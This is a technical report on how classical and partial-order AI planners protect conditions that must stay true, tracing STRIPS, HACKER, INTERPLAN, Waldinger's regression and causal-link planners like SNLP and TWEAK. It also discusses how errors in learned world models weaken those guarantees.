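# Invariant-preservation constraints in classical planning and in learned agents

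## States, actions and conditions that must stay true

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out a course of action before carrying it out. A planner starts from a description of the current state of the world, a goal and a list of available actions, and searches for a sequence of those actions that reaches the goal. Often the plan must also leave certain things unchanged. A robot fetching a part from a crowded shelf should leave the other parts standing, and a program that frees disk space should not do so by erasing the only copy of a file. To enforce such a requirement, someone can specify a condition that must stay true, and the planner then rejects any action that would make it false.

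A *protected condition* is a statement that the planner must keep true. An action that makes it false is a *protection violation*, and the *exclusion test* detects such an action before the planner accepts it. Planners have used protected conditions since the early 1970s, at first to stop one part of a plan from spoiling another. Cohen (1982), in *Planning and Problem Solving*, gives the example of someone who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. If they paint the ladder first, they cannot stand on it to reach the ceiling, so "the ladder is fit to stand on" has to stay true until the ceiling is done. (Planning researchers found the same problem in the Sussman anomaly, a puzzle with toy blocks.) Later, users began to supply their own conditions, mostly for safety.

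A planner can reject a harmful action only if it can predict the harm. For early planners, a person wrote down what each action does. Many current systems learn this from data, and what they learn is partly wrong. It is far from obvious that a guarantee designed for hand-written descriptions still holds for learned ones.

### How a planner describes an action

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (2021) follows the usual convention for states: a state is the set of facts that are true, and every fact outside the set counts as false. The standard toy example is the blocks world, which has a table, some blocks and a robot hand. Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990), in *AI Planning*, show it in this state:

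Ontable(A), Clear(A), On(B, C), Clear(B), Ontable(C), Handempty

Block A stands alone on the table, B sits on C, and the hand is empty. A block is clear when nothing is on top of it. Clear(C) is not in the set and is therefore false, which is correct because B is on C.

The format for actions comes from a problem-solving program for robots, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described while they were still writing it. A STRIPS action has *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before it can take place. It also has an *add list* of facts that it makes true and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. Hendler and colleagues use the action Pickup(x), where x stands for any block:

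- Preconditions: Ontable(x), Handempty, Clear(x)
- Delete list: Ontable(x), Handempty, Clear(x)
- Add list: Holding(x)

To apply the action, the planner checks the preconditions, strikes out the facts on the delete list and then writes in the facts on the add list. Pickup(A), in the state above, gives

On(B, C), Clear(B), Ontable(C), Holding(A)

Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, write the same rule as a formula, with s for the state before the action, a for the action and s′ for the state after it:

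s′ = (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a)

The backslash removes facts from the state, and the ∪ adds them. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) still uses the same delete and add lists.

Three facts in the example, On(B, C), Clear(B) and Ontable(C), stayed true after the action because neither list mentions them. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this convention to address the *frame problem*, the problem of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. An earlier system by the computer scientist Cordell Green needed a special axiom stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves, and after every move the program might have to prove again that a given box had stayed put. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, estimates that M actions and N properties require almost M × N such axioms, so twenty actions and fifty properties would need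 nearly a thousand. The STRIPS convention removes the need for these axioms, but if someone defining an action forgets to list an effect, the planner predicts that the effect does not happen.

The term *world model* has changed meaning since 1970, when Nilsson and Fikes used it for what this report calls a state. It now means whatever an agent uses to predict what its actions will do. An *action model*, which describes each action by its preconditions and effects, is the symbolic kind of world model.

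### The exclusion test

Write P for the protected condition. Action a violates P in state s if

P holds in s, and P does not hold in (s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a).

Suppose P is On(B, C) and the planner is considering Pickup(A) in the state above. P holds before the action and the new state still contains it, so Pickup(A) passes the test. Now let P be Ontable(A) instead. It also holds before the action, but the delete list removes it and the add list does not put it back, so Pickup(A) fails. If every plan that reaches the goal involves lifting A, the problem has no solution as long as Ontable(A) is protected.

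When P is a single fact, the planner can check for a violation without computing the new state. The action violates P if P is true now and is on the delete list but not the add list. When P requires a fact to stay false, as in "the hand is not holding A", the action violates P if that fact is on the add list. Compound conditions need the full computation. For example, Pickup(A) makes the first half of "A is on the table or B is on C" false, but the condition still holds if B is on C. A simpler check that rejected any action deleting a fact mentioned in P would wrongly reject Pickup(A) here.

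Under the first clause of the definition, an action cannot violate a condition that is already false, so a planner that must keep P true throughout has to check separately that P is true at the start. Some planners get the same results by working backward with *regression*, which computes the weakest condition that must hold before an action for P to hold after it.

### Three meanings of "invariant"

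Researchers call a condition of this sort an invariant, but they use the word for three different things.

A planner may protect a fact for only part of a plan. Suppose the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. From the state above, Pickup(A) followed by Stack(A, B) will build it. Stack(A, B) requires B to be clear, so Clear(B) must stay true until that action. The action then deletes Clear(B), which no later step needs. A planner that protected Clear(B) for the whole plan would rule out the only sensible way to build the tower.

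A user may also require a condition to hold in every state, from first to last. For example, B might have to stay on C because it covers something fragile. The condition applies even if no step of the plan depends on it. The planner must reject any plan that breaks it even briefly, including plans that put B back on C before the end.

Some properties hold in every state the planner can reach because they are true at the start and every applicable action preserves them, so the planner doesn't need to test for them. In the blocks world, for example, the hand is never both empty and holding a block. Pickup(x) deletes Handempty when it adds Holding(x), Stack(x, y) does the reverse, and the other actions follow the same pattern. Such an invariant follows from the action model, so it holds for a real hand only as far as the model is accurate.

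### What makes the test exact

The exclusion test guarantees by induction that P holds throughout the plan. P holds in the initial state, and the planner allows only actions after which P still holds, so P holds after every action. This proves that P holds in the planner's description of the world. For P to hold in the world itself, the initial state must be known, the effect lists must be complete, each action must have a single predictable result, and nothing else may change the world in the meantime.

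The classical assumptions that Nau lists in *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning* include full knowledge of the state, determinism, no outside events, a finite world and no concurrent actions. He does not mention complete effect lists separately, presumably because the format already assumes them. Nau notes that most real environments break the assumptions and so cause prediction errors, which he accepts if they are infrequent and do no severe damage. The requirement of no severe damage is a problem for protected conditions, since people tend to protect a condition because breaking it would be harmful.

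The assumption that nothing else changes the world matters more than it seems to. Under it, an agent that runs out of admissible actions can do nothing, and P stays true. But if a car is travelling towards a wall, doing nothing leads to a crash. Cohen's example is a roving vehicle on a distant planet, which has to compare what it finds with what its plan predicted and replan when the two differ. That is sound practice, but the comparison can reveal a violation only after it has happened.

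Action descriptions have two further problems. The first, the *qualification problem*, is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. Lecture slides from Michigan Technological University give the example of Pickup, which requires that the block not be glued or nailed to the table, among many other conditions. The second is that a failed attempt may have its own effects, but the add and delete lists describe only the effects of success. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence*, the standard accounts do not distinguish actions that one cannot attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from those that one can attempt but would expect to go wrong, such as withdrawing money from an account without funds.

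The *ramification problem* is that actions have indirect effects, which the lists easily miss. For example, a person who walks into a room also brings in the shirt they are wearing. The same encyclopedia entry has an example from the computer scientist Fangzhen Lin that shows how a missed effect can make the exclusion test fail. A suitcase has two locks and is open exactly when both locks are open. Suppose the left lock is already open, the protected condition is that the suitcase stays shut, and the action is to open the right lock. The action lists only its direct effect, which is that the right lock is now open. Since unlisted facts are assumed not to change, the suitcase counts as shut both before and after the action, and the planner admits the action even though it opens the suitcase.

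Nilsson and Fikes had already encountered a version of this problem. A program can derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other. When one box moves, the delete list may cover its old position but not the derived fact. They therefore divided facts into primitive ones, which the delete lists must cover, and derived ones, each stored with a record of the primitive facts it depends on. The program deletes a derived fact when the facts supporting it are deleted. This would solve the suitcase problem if somebody had recorded how the suitcase's state depends on its locks. They also let the program delete facts that were merely no longer certain, and accepted that it would sometimes delete a true one. Erring this way is better for a protected fact, because an unnecessary deletion only deprives the planner of a usable action, while a missed deletion voids the guarantee.

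### Learned agents and the errors in their models

A *learned agent* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Its *policy* is the function that picks an action in each situation, sometimes by sampling from a probability distribution. A policy can perform well without predicting anything, in which case the exclusion test has no predictions to check. A *learned world model*, trained on records of past events, predicts the next situation from the current one and an action.

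Such a model may be a neural network with no readable parts, or it may look like STRIPS. Reiter and colleagues train a network on records of a state, an action's name and the state that followed, then read the preconditions and the two lists off the network's parameters. They count the result as equivalent to the true model if it generates exactly the same successor states from any state of any problem in the domain. An exclusion test would reject the same transitions on an equivalent model as on the true one. A model that isn't equivalent can be wrong in several places, which need different repairs.

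The agent may misjudge the current state. Suppose the condition is again "A is on the table or B is on C", and B has fallen off C but the camera did not detect it. Pickup(A) passes the test because the agent's recorded state still has B on C, but the action actually leaves both halves of the condition false. This happens even though the action model is correct, because its input is wrong.

An action's list of effects may be incomplete. In *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out in time, but this also brings out the bomb, which is on the wagon too. Learned models are prone to such omissions where the data are thin. Reiter and colleagues' training objective favours the fewest effects that still predict the recorded transitions, so it gives no support for including an effect that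 never appears in the records. It also favours the most restrictive preconditions that the data allow, which should prevent the action from being used in some of the states where a missing effect would matter.

Many learned models give several possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities can be wrong even when the list of outcomes is right. Suppose the hand drops a block in 10% of attempts, but the model estimates 1%. Over twenty independent pickups, the model's estimated chance of no drop is about 82%, while the true chance is about 12%. A *shield*, a component that blocks or replaces a learned agent's action when a model predicts that the action is unsafe, is subject to the same error if it relies on those probabilities.

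Lastly, the vocabulary may lack a fact that matters. Designers generally pick a small set of facts that they consider important, according to the encyclopedia's entry on logic-based AI. If glue is not among them, the model cannot record that A is stuck to B or predict that Pickup(A) will lift both. More data described in the same terms will not help, because the effect of the glue will just look like noise. Sometimes the missing fact is needed to state the protected condition itself. Without a fact for "someone is standing under the load", nobody can write a condition that forbids it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the point more generally, as the encyclopedia's entry on the frame problem recounts. The assumption that most things stay as they are is justified only under the right choice of objects and predicates (the properties and relations from which facts are built). Reiter and colleagues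 assume that the learner knows all the predicates from the start, so even a model that meets their demanding standard of equivalence can miss a fact that those predicates cannot express.

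## First planners to protect achieved goals, 1971 to 1977

The first conditions that planners protected were their own intermediate results. A goal often has several parts, and a planner that works on them one at a time can undo an early part while working on a later one. STRIPS, whose action format most later planners adopted, did not guard against this, according to *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, a paper from Tate's doctoral research at Edinburgh in the mid-1970s. When an action undid a goal that STRIPS had already achieved, the program continued as if nothing had happened. Protection appeared two years after STRIPS in HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

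### The three-block problem

Tate compares the programs on a puzzle from Sussman's work, now known as the Sussman anomaly. Block C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, or On(A, B) and On(B, C). There are two actions:

- PutOn(x, y) moves block x onto block y. Both must be clear. It adds On(x, y) and deletes Clear(y). If x was on some other block u, it also deletes On(x, u) and adds Clear(u).
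- ClearOff(x), which Tate abbreviates to ACTCL, takes every block off the top of x. The planner can always apply it.

The shortest plan has three steps: ClearOff(A), PutOn(B, C), PutOn(A, B). A person can find it easily, but it is awkward for a planner that finishes one goal before starting the next. Achieving On(A, B) takes two steps, clearing A and putting A on B, and the planner has to put B on C between them.

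STRIPS used *means-ends analysis*. It compared the goal with the current state, chose an action that would add a missing fact, and then worked on whichever preconditions of that action were false. Unless it had other information, it assumed that it could achieve the parts of the goal in the order given. On the three-block problem it produced this plan:

1. ClearOff(A) moves C to the table, because A must be clear.
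2. PutOn(A, B) achieves On(A, B).
3. ClearOff(B) takes A off again, because B must be clear before it can move.
4. PutOn(B, C) achieves On(B, C).
5. PutOn(A, B) achieves On(A, B) for the second time.

Step 3 undoes step 2. STRIPS needed step 5 because On(A, B) was missing when it compared the new state with the goal, but it had no record of having achieved On(A, B) before. Tate notes that starting with On(B, C) is worse. STRIPS puts B on C while C is still on A, so it has to dismantle the pile to clear A, and the plan grows to six steps if it keeps retrying the goals in that order.

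The wasted moves do no harm here because the robot can always rebuild what it took apart. In the Keys and Boxes problem, a test devised by the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie and described in *INTERPLAN* (Tate 1974), the robot cannot always undo its moves. It has to take a red object out of a room. Everything by the door is red. The objects at one of two boxes are all keys, but the robot does not know which box, and it can leave only if there is a key by the door. Its pickup action takes an unpredictable selection of the objects at a place. Once the robot has dropped keys by the door, it can no longer be sure of picking up something red there, and it has no way to sort the pile. It has to set a red object aside on the table before it brings objects from both boxes to the door. Tate gives a plan of sixteen actions and says that a solver like STRIPS cannot find a solution.

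### HACKER and the protection violation

HACKER wrote small programs to achieve goals and then debugged them. *Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973) shows the code that HACKER generated for a goal with several parts. The code achieves the parts one at a time, adds each to a list of protected facts once it is achieved, and clears the list at the end. If a move would make a listed fact false, the routine that moves blocks returns an error instead. This is an exclusion test, and the term "protection violation" comes from its error message.

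Sussman's example uses the same tower. HACKER's first program achieves On(A, B), protects it and starts on On(B, C). B has to be clear, so the program tries to put A on the table, and the routine returns "PROTECTION VIOLATION (ON A B)". HACKER then looks back through the steps that led to the move. Choosing another destination for A does not help, because any move would break On(A, B). Making space on C first does not help either, because B would still have to be clear. The program therefore cannot achieve On(B, C) while On(A, B) is protected. On(A, B) is protected only because the program achieved it first, so HACKER rewrites the program to achieve On(B, C) first.

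Sussman had not yet coded this debugging knowledge when he wrote the report in January 1973. His thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (1973), followed in August and presents HACKER as a program that improves with practice by keeping the procedures it writes. Sussman calls the rewritten program correct, and it is if all three blocks start on the table. If C starts on A, the new order fails too. The program puts B on C and protects On(B, C). To achieve On(A, B), it must then clear A by moving C, but it has to take B off C first, which causes a second violation.

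Tate reports that HACKER then allowed the violation and ended up with the same result as STRIPS. It had detected both conflicts, but its only repair was to reverse the two goals. Neither order worked, so it could continue only by giving up the protection.

HACKER also used the list of protected facts before any violation occurred. In another of Sussman's examples, the goal is to have A and B side by side on C. HACKER puts A in the middle of C, leaving no room for B. HACKER usually makes room by removing clutter, which it defines as objects whose position is not protected. On(A, C) is on the list, so A does not count as clutter. HACKER instead pushes A towards the edge, which makes room for B and keeps On(A, C) true. The push is allowed because HACKER protected only the fact that A was on C, not A's place on C.

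### How INTERPLAN used each violation

Tate's own planner, INTERPLAN, uses violations to decide what to try next. Tate defines a goal's *holding period* as the time it must stay true after the planner achieves it. A violation occurs when an action breaks a goal within its holding period. INTERPLAN can then reverse the order of the two main goals, as HACKER did, or move only the subgoal that caused the violation. Tate calls this second repair *promotion*.

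The trace that Tate published for the three-block problem contains three attempts, each starting again from the initial state:

| Order of goals | Actions tried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| On(A, B), On(B, C) | ClearOff(A), PutOn(A, B), ClearOff(B) | ClearOff(B) breaks On(A, B), so INTERPLAN reverses the goals |
| On(B, C), On(A, B) | PutOn(B, C), ClearOff(A) | ClearOff(A) breaks On(B, C), so INTERPLAN promotes Clear(A) |
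| Clear(A), On(B, C), On(A, B) | ClearOff(A), PutOn(B, C), PutOn(A, B) | No violation |

The last row is the three-step plan. INTERPLAN found it in about 2.1 seconds of processor time.

Promotion would not have fixed the first attempt, because On(A, B) and Clear(B) can never be true together. Even if the robot clears B earlier, B stops being clear once A is on top of it. In the second attempt, On(B, C) and Clear(A) can both be true. The conflict arises only because C is still on A when the robot puts B on C, so clearing A first avoids the conflict.

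INTERPLAN moves the offending subgoal to just before the goal it broke. Tate argues that one trial of the opposite order is enough, and that moving the subgoal any earlier would risk new conflicts with the goals in between. The subgoal may still conflict with an earlier goal and have to move again. Tate says his approach cannot solve a problem in which two goals conflict in both orders, whatever actions the planner uses to achieve them.

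The alternative was to search every way of interleaving the goals and their subgoals. In the three-block problem, each of the two goals has two preconditions that must come before it, so the six items have 80 possible orders. A planner that can only reverse the two goals, or the two preconditions of a goal, can reach only eight of these, none of which gives the three-step plan. In *Using Goal Structure to Direct Search in a Problem Solver*, Tate (1975) considers it inefficient to search the whole space by backtracking. INTERPLAN starts with the simple order and changes it only where a violation shows that it fails.

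### Waldinger's method and regression

In the mid-1970s, Richard Waldinger at the Stanford Research Institute developed a method that changes the plan rather than the order of the goals, as Tate's method had done. *Achieving Several Goals Simultaneously* (Waldinger, 1981), a reprint of the original paper, describes the method. To achieve P and Q together, the planner first finds a plan for P. It then protects P and modifies the plan until the plan also achieves Q. A *protection point* marks the place in the plan where a relation has to be true, and the planner rejects any modification that would make the relation false there.

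Suppose P is On(A, B) and the planner has the plan ClearOff(A), PutOn(A, B), with P protected at the end. It must also achieve Q, which is On(B, C). It cannot do this by adding steps at the end, because B must be clear before it can be moved, and A is on it. The planner therefore looks for an earlier place to achieve Q, so it must know what has to be true before PutOn(A, B) for Q to be true after it.

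Regression answers that question. One of Waldinger's examples is to pass the condition "C is clear" back over the step "put A on B". There are two ways for C to be clear afterwards. Either it was clear already, or A was the block on top of it and the step has just moved A away. If PutOn(A, B) is applicable, then

Clear(C) holds after PutOn(A, B) exactly when Clear(C) or On(A, C) holds before it.

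Regression restates the STRIPS rule for add and delete lists as a condition on the state before the action. It also gives another way to do the exclusion test, because an action violates P in exactly those states where P holds and the regressed form of P does not.

Passing On(B, C) back over PutOn(A, B) is simple, because moving A does not affect whether B is on C. So On(B, C) must be true before PutOn(A, B), and the planner can insert PutOn(B, C) there. B and C are both clear then, since ClearOff(A) has just put C on the table. The planner must also check that the later steps still work after the insertion. PutOn(A, B) needs A and B to be clear, and PutOn(B, C) covers neither of them. The resulting plan is ClearOff(A), PutOn(B, C), PutOn(A, B), which never requires taking A off B.

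The method also works if the planner starts with the other goal, On(B, C). The plan for it is the single step PutOn(B, C), and clearing A afterwards would undo that goal. Clear(A) passes back over PutOn(B, C) unchanged, because in this state B is not on A. The planner can therefore clear A before moving B, as INTERPLAN did when it promoted Clear(A). Tate notes in his comparison of the systems that David Warren's 1974 planner, WARPLAN, could also insert new actions anywhere in an existing plan.

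Waldinger applied his method to blocks and to two small computer programs, one that exchanges the values of two variables and one that sorts three variables. The planner needs regression rules, which specify how each kind of step affects each kind of relation. Where there is no rule, the planner treats the relation as unchanged by the step, which is the STRIPS convention applied backward.

The default can cause errors where it is false. Suppose someone forgets to write the rule that ClearOff(B) makes On(A, B) false. The planner has the plan ClearOff(A), PutOn(A, B) and appends ClearOff(B), PutOn(B, C). To check the protection point, it passes On(A, B) back from the end of the plan. The condition passes unchanged over PutOn(B, C), then over ClearOff(B) because the rule is missing, and reaches PutOn(A, B), which makes it true. The planner finds no violation and accepts the plan. When the robot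 carries it out, B ends up on C and A on the table.

This is worse than the failure in STRIPS. STRIPS had no protection, but its action descriptions were correct, so its predicted state showed that On(A, B) had become false, and it added a fifth step to restore it. With the missing rule, the predicted final state contains both goals, so the planner has no reason to make a repair. The protection test and the final comparison with the goal use the same description of ClearOff(B), so a single omission makes both fail. Waldinger is concerned with what he calls "influential actions", which may have far-reaching effects. He proposes a "skeleton model" of the changing world that makes them easier to represent, but the default still applies to any effect without a rule.

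### Why a planner may have to break what it has achieved

Allowing a violation, as HACKER does, is sometimes necessary. A planner that never allows one is not *complete*, meaning that it can fail to find a plan when one exists. Suppose that A is already on B, C is next to them on the table, and the goal is the same tower as before. B cannot move onto C until A comes off, so every possible plan breaks On(A, B) and later restores it. ClearOff(B), PutOn(B, C), PutOn(A, B) does so in three steps. A planner that protects On(A, B) from the start will reject all of these plans.

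Changing the order of the goals avoids the difficulty. If the planner works on On(B, C) first, it can move A before it begins to protect On(A, B). Protecting the parts of a goal can rule out a valid plan only if the protection begins too early. In any plan that reaches the goal, each part of the goal has a last moment at which it becomes true (the start, if it is true throughout). It must stay true from then on, because otherwise a later step would have had to restore it. Protecting each part from that moment therefore does not rule out the plan. A planner gets into difficulty because, when it first achieves a goal, it cannot determine whether it will have to achieve it again.

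The same argument applies to preconditions. A fact that a step needs must stay true from the last time it becomes true before that step until the step itself, and after that the planner no longer has to protect it. Later planners recorded these intervals as causal links. A planner that protected every subgoal for the rest of the plan could not find even the three-step plan for the Sussman anomaly, because PutOn(B, C) needs Clear(C) and then deletes it.

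The Sussman anomaly does not require a planner to undo a goal. In the three-step plan, both On(B, C) and On(A, B) stay true once the robot has achieved them. HACKER considered too few orders to find this plan, so it would have found no plan at all if it had refused to allow the second violation. INTERPLAN and Waldinger's planner found the three-step plan without undoing any goal. How much a strict exclusion test limits a planner therefore depends partly on how widely the planner searches for alternatives.

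These methods also don't protect a fact that the planner has not put on its list. Tate gives the example of exchanging the values of two computer registers when the only action copies a value from one register to another. If the planner begins by copying register 2 into register 1, it achieves half of the goal but destroys the value that it needs for the other half. It has not undone any achieved goal, so a test of achieved goals alone finds no violation. Reversing the order of the goals destroys the other value instead. The planner has to save one of the values in a third register first. To detect the problem, it would have to protect the original value of register 1 before it had achieved anything.

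The programs themselves selected which facts to protect, in order to reach the goal with less wasted work. HACKER dropped its protections when it had finished, or earlier if they blocked progress. This was reasonable when the only requirement was to build the tower. But HACKER would have returned the same five-step plan to a user who needed A to stay on B once it was first put there. Such a user needs a condition that takes priority over the goal, which planners did not offer until the 1990s.

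## Protection intervals in partial-order planners, 1975 to 2000

HACKER and INTERPLAN kept the steps of an unfinished plan in a definite order, and much of their computation went into detecting that the order was wrong. Starting with Earl Sacerdoti's NOAH in 1975, planners began to leave steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. Such a planner cannot check for broken goals by running through its plan, because the order of the steps is not fully decided. Most of these planners instead recorded an interval for each fact, during which the fact had to stay true.

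### Leaving the order open

If a plan needs six independent steps and a seventh that turns out to be impossible, a planner that fixes the order early may try all 720 orders of the six before it fails. Nau, in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning*, uses this kind of waste to motivate *least commitment*, which means putting off decisions about order, and about which objects an action applies to, until they are necessary.

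A *partial-order plan* is a set of steps with some constraints of the form "this step comes before that one". Kambhampati, Knoblock and Yang (1995), in *Planning as refinement search*, treat it as a description of the set of action sequences that satisfy its constraints. The planner adds steps and constraints until it can pick a working sequence from that set. Weld (1994), in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*, calls this refinement, as opposed to retraction, in which a planner removes what it added earlier.

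NOAH was hard to understand. Chapman (1985), in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals*, says he set out to copy it exactly. After four readings of Sacerdoti's account and three misconceived attempts, he had a planner that worked, but he did not know why. NOAH also could not undo a bad choice, so it could fail on problems that had solutions. Tate added backtracking in his next planner, NONLIN, in 1976. Chapman wrote his own planner, TWEAK, to state the method precisely enough to prove that it works.

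### Causal links and threats

A *causal link* records that one step supplies a fact that another step needs. The course slides *Automated (AI) Planning* give the example of a traveller who buys plane tickets and has to bring them to the airport. The link runs from buying the tickets to using them, and it protects the fact that the traveller has them. Putting the tickets down to open a taxi door would break the link. A step that could break a link is called a *threat*.

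The best-known algorithm built on causal links is SNLP, which McAllester and Rosenblatt (1991), in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, derived from NONLIN. The plan begins with two dummy steps. Start has the initial facts as its effects, and Finish has the goals as its preconditions. The planner then repeats the following steps, which Knoblock and Yang (1994), in *Evaluating the Trade-offs in Partial-Order Planning Algorithms*, set out in more formal terms:

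1. If every precondition has a supplier and there are no threats, return the plan.
2. If there is a threat, resolve it and go back to 1.
3. Otherwise, pick a precondition that has no supplier.
4. Choose a step that adds the missing fact. It can be a step already in the plan or a new one, whose own preconditions then need suppliers too. Place it before the step that needs the fact and record the link.
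5. Check every link for threats and go back to 1.

The planner can resolve a threat in three ways:

- *Demotion* places the threatening step before the supplier.
- *Promotion* places it after the step that needs the fact. (Tate had used the word for moving a subgoal earlier.)
- *Separation* rules out the choice of objects that causes the conflict. If a step puts some block on y, and the planner has not yet chosen y, the step threatens Clear(C) only if y could be C. The planner can add the constraint y ≠ C.

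If none of these fits the existing constraints, the planner backtracks and chooses a different supplier or a different way to resolve an earlier threat.

Chapman's solution to the three-block problem is easy to express with causal links. C starts on A, and the goal is On(A, B) and On(B, C). Chapman uses NewTower(x), which moves a single clear block to the table, instead of ClearOff.

- The planner adds PutOn(A, B) and PutOn(B, C) to supply the two goals and leaves them unordered.
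- PutOn(B, C) needs Clear(B), which Start supplies. PutOn(A, B) deletes Clear(B), so it threatens this link. Nothing can come before Start, so the planner places PutOn(A, B) after PutOn(B, C).
- PutOn(A, B) needs Clear(A). The planner adds NewTower(C) to supply it.
- NewTower(C) needs Clear(C), which Start supplies. PutOn(B, C) deletes Clear(C), so the planner places it after NewTower(C).

The only order left is NewTower(C), PutOn(B, C), PutOn(A, B). INTERPLAN needed three attempts to find the equivalent plan. If the planner here picks the right suppliers, as Chapman assumes for the example, it discards nothing.

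Causal links also allow a planner to break a goal and restore it. Suppose the goal is to have A on B and B on C, but A is already on B and C is beside them on the table. The planner may first let Start supply On(A, B) to Finish. This link covers the whole plan, so moving A off B is a threat that the planner cannot resolve. It backtracks and adds a new PutOn(A, B) step to supply On(A, B) instead. The link now begins at that step, so A can come off B before it.

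### Three policies on what to protect

TWEAK keeps no lasting record of causal links. Each time it needs to know whether a precondition holds, it checks the whole plan with a rule that Chapman calls the *modal truth criterion*. If all the steps name specific objects, the rule is that p is true just before step S, in every order the constraints allow, exactly when

- some step that must come before S adds p, and
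- for every step C that might come before S and deletes p, some step that must come between C and S adds p again.

Chapman calls C a clobberer and the step that repairs the damage a white knight. A partial-order plan can have exponentially many complete orders, but the planner can apply this rule in time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of steps.

The full rule also covers steps whose objects the planner has not yet chosen, which makes it more permissive than causal links. Suppose one step clears B, the next puts something on an unspecified block x, and the last clears x. B is clear at the end whether or not x is B, but the last step supplies Clear(B) if x is B, and the first step does if it isn't. TWEAK can accept the plan without deciding whether x is B, while a causal-link planner has to decide this before it can identify the supplier.

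NONLIN records a link for every precondition and from then on protects that precondition against deletion. Once the planner has resolved every threat, the links guarantee that the preconditions hold in all possible orders of the steps, so it never has to work this out separately.

SNLP also treats a step as a threat to a link if the step adds the protected fact again. Knoblock and Yang call this a *positive threat*, and a step that deletes the fact a *negative threat*. Adding a fact that is already true does no harm, but treating it as a threat avoids duplicate work. Suppose step S needs p, and steps X and Y both add it. NONLIN can choose either X or Y as the supplier and leave the other anywhere before S. Both versions include the sequences X, Y, S and Y, X, S, so the planner may examine the same plans twice. In SNLP, if X is the supplier, Y may not fall between X and S. The supplier is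 therefore always the last step to add p before S, and each sequence belongs to only one version. McAllester and Rosenblatt call this property *systematicity*.

### What the proofs assume

McAllester and Rosenblitt describe SNLP as sound, complete and systematic. Soundness means that every plan it returns reaches the goal, and completeness means that it finds a plan if one exists. Soundness can be proved by induction over the steps, in any order the constraints allow. If all the earlier steps have worked as described, then each precondition of the next step has been added by the step that supplies it and not deleted since, so the next step works too.

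The argument requires that the supplier actually add the fact. Its other assumptions are the same as those of the exclusion test, including complete delete lists and no outside events. Pryor and Collins (1996) give the example of a plan to drive somewhere, which assumes that nobody else will use the car and empty its tank. They point out that such idealisations make proofs of correctness and completeness possible.

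If an action's description omits a deletion, a partial-order planner can return a plan that fails in some of the orders it allows. Suppose the description of PutOn(A, B) does not list Clear(B) among the facts it deletes. In the three-block problem, the planner then finds no threat to the link that supplies Clear(B) for putting B on C, so it leaves the two moves unordered. The plan works if the robot puts B on C first and fails if it starts with A. Testing the plan once might not reveal the mistake. Listing a deletion that never happens is again the safer mistake, since the planner only guards against a threat that does not exist. Listing an added fact that never appears is not safe, because the planner may rely on that step to supply the fact and return a plan that fails.

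Chapman's proofs about TWEAK assume that actions have fixed effects, with no indirect consequences and no uncertainty, and he says that this makes most domains impossible to represent. He also gives theorems suggesting that no efficient general-purpose planner can handle more expressive actions. TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists, but it may search forever if none exists. No general method could avoid this, since Chapman shows that a planning problem of this kind, with an infinite initial state, can encode any computation.

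Some later planners allowed richer actions, which made reasoning harder. In 1992 Penberthy and Weld built UCPOP on SNLP, adding effects that occur only under some condition. The planner can also resolve a threat from such an effect by making its condition false. In Dennett's robot example, pulling the wagon moves the bomb only because the bomb is on the wagon, so a planner that had to keep the bomb where it was could have the robot unload it first. Weld and Etzioni later extended this kind of threat detection to harmful side effects.

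### When protection saves work

All three policies give correct plans under these assumptions, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of speed. Knoblock and Yang estimate the size of the search as b^d, where b is the number of alternatives at each decision and d is the number of decisions on the way to a solution. They break the second number down as

d = f × N × P × t × v

Here N is the number of steps in the solution and P the number of preconditions per step. The planner works on a fraction f of those preconditions, visits each one v times and finds t threats each time. (The formula is only a rough guide, since it gives a depth of zero if there are no threats.)

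f and v are both 1 for SNLP and NONLIN because each precondition gets exactly one link. TWEAK can skip a precondition that already holds, which lowers f, but it may have to return to one that a later step has broken, which raises v. SNLP has the largest t because it counts positive threats as well as negative ones, but the extra constraints leave fewer possible suppliers for each fact, so b should be smaller.

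To test these predictions, Knoblock and Yang built an artificial domain in which each goal takes two steps, and the first step supplies the precondition of the second. They gave some steps an extra effect that either added (a positive interaction) or deleted (a negative interaction) the precondition of a step belonging to a neighbouring goal. There were always nine interactions, and the mix ranged from all positive to all negative. For each mix, they ran SNLP and versions of NONLIN and TWEAK, both adapted from the SNLP program, on 20 random problems with a limit of 120 seconds of processor time per problem.

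No policy was fastest in every case. TWEAK was much faster than SNLP and NONLIN when most interactions were positive, but SNLP and NONLIN did better when most were negative. NONLIN was never significantly better than SNLP, though it was slightly faster when most interactions were positive.

Positive interactions make some preconditions true without extra planning. TWEAK worked on only about 60 to 80% of the preconditions in most problems, because the others already held. SNLP still had to record a link for every one of them and then decide where to put each step that added the fact again. SNLP and NONLIN took longer than 120 seconds on some of these problems, so the search depths that Knoblock and Yang report for them are too low.

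Negative interactions break facts that TWEAK has already dealt with, so it has to go back to them. On average it visited each precondition fewer than 1.2 times, but every extra decision multiplies the number of plans to consider. Protection prevents these return visits. It also forces the steps into a nearly fixed order early on, which leaves fewer alternatives and fewer opportunities for new threats. Knoblock and Yang had not predicted how large this last effect would be. When positive interactions dominated, NONLIN detected fewer threats than TWEAK even though it protected more facts.

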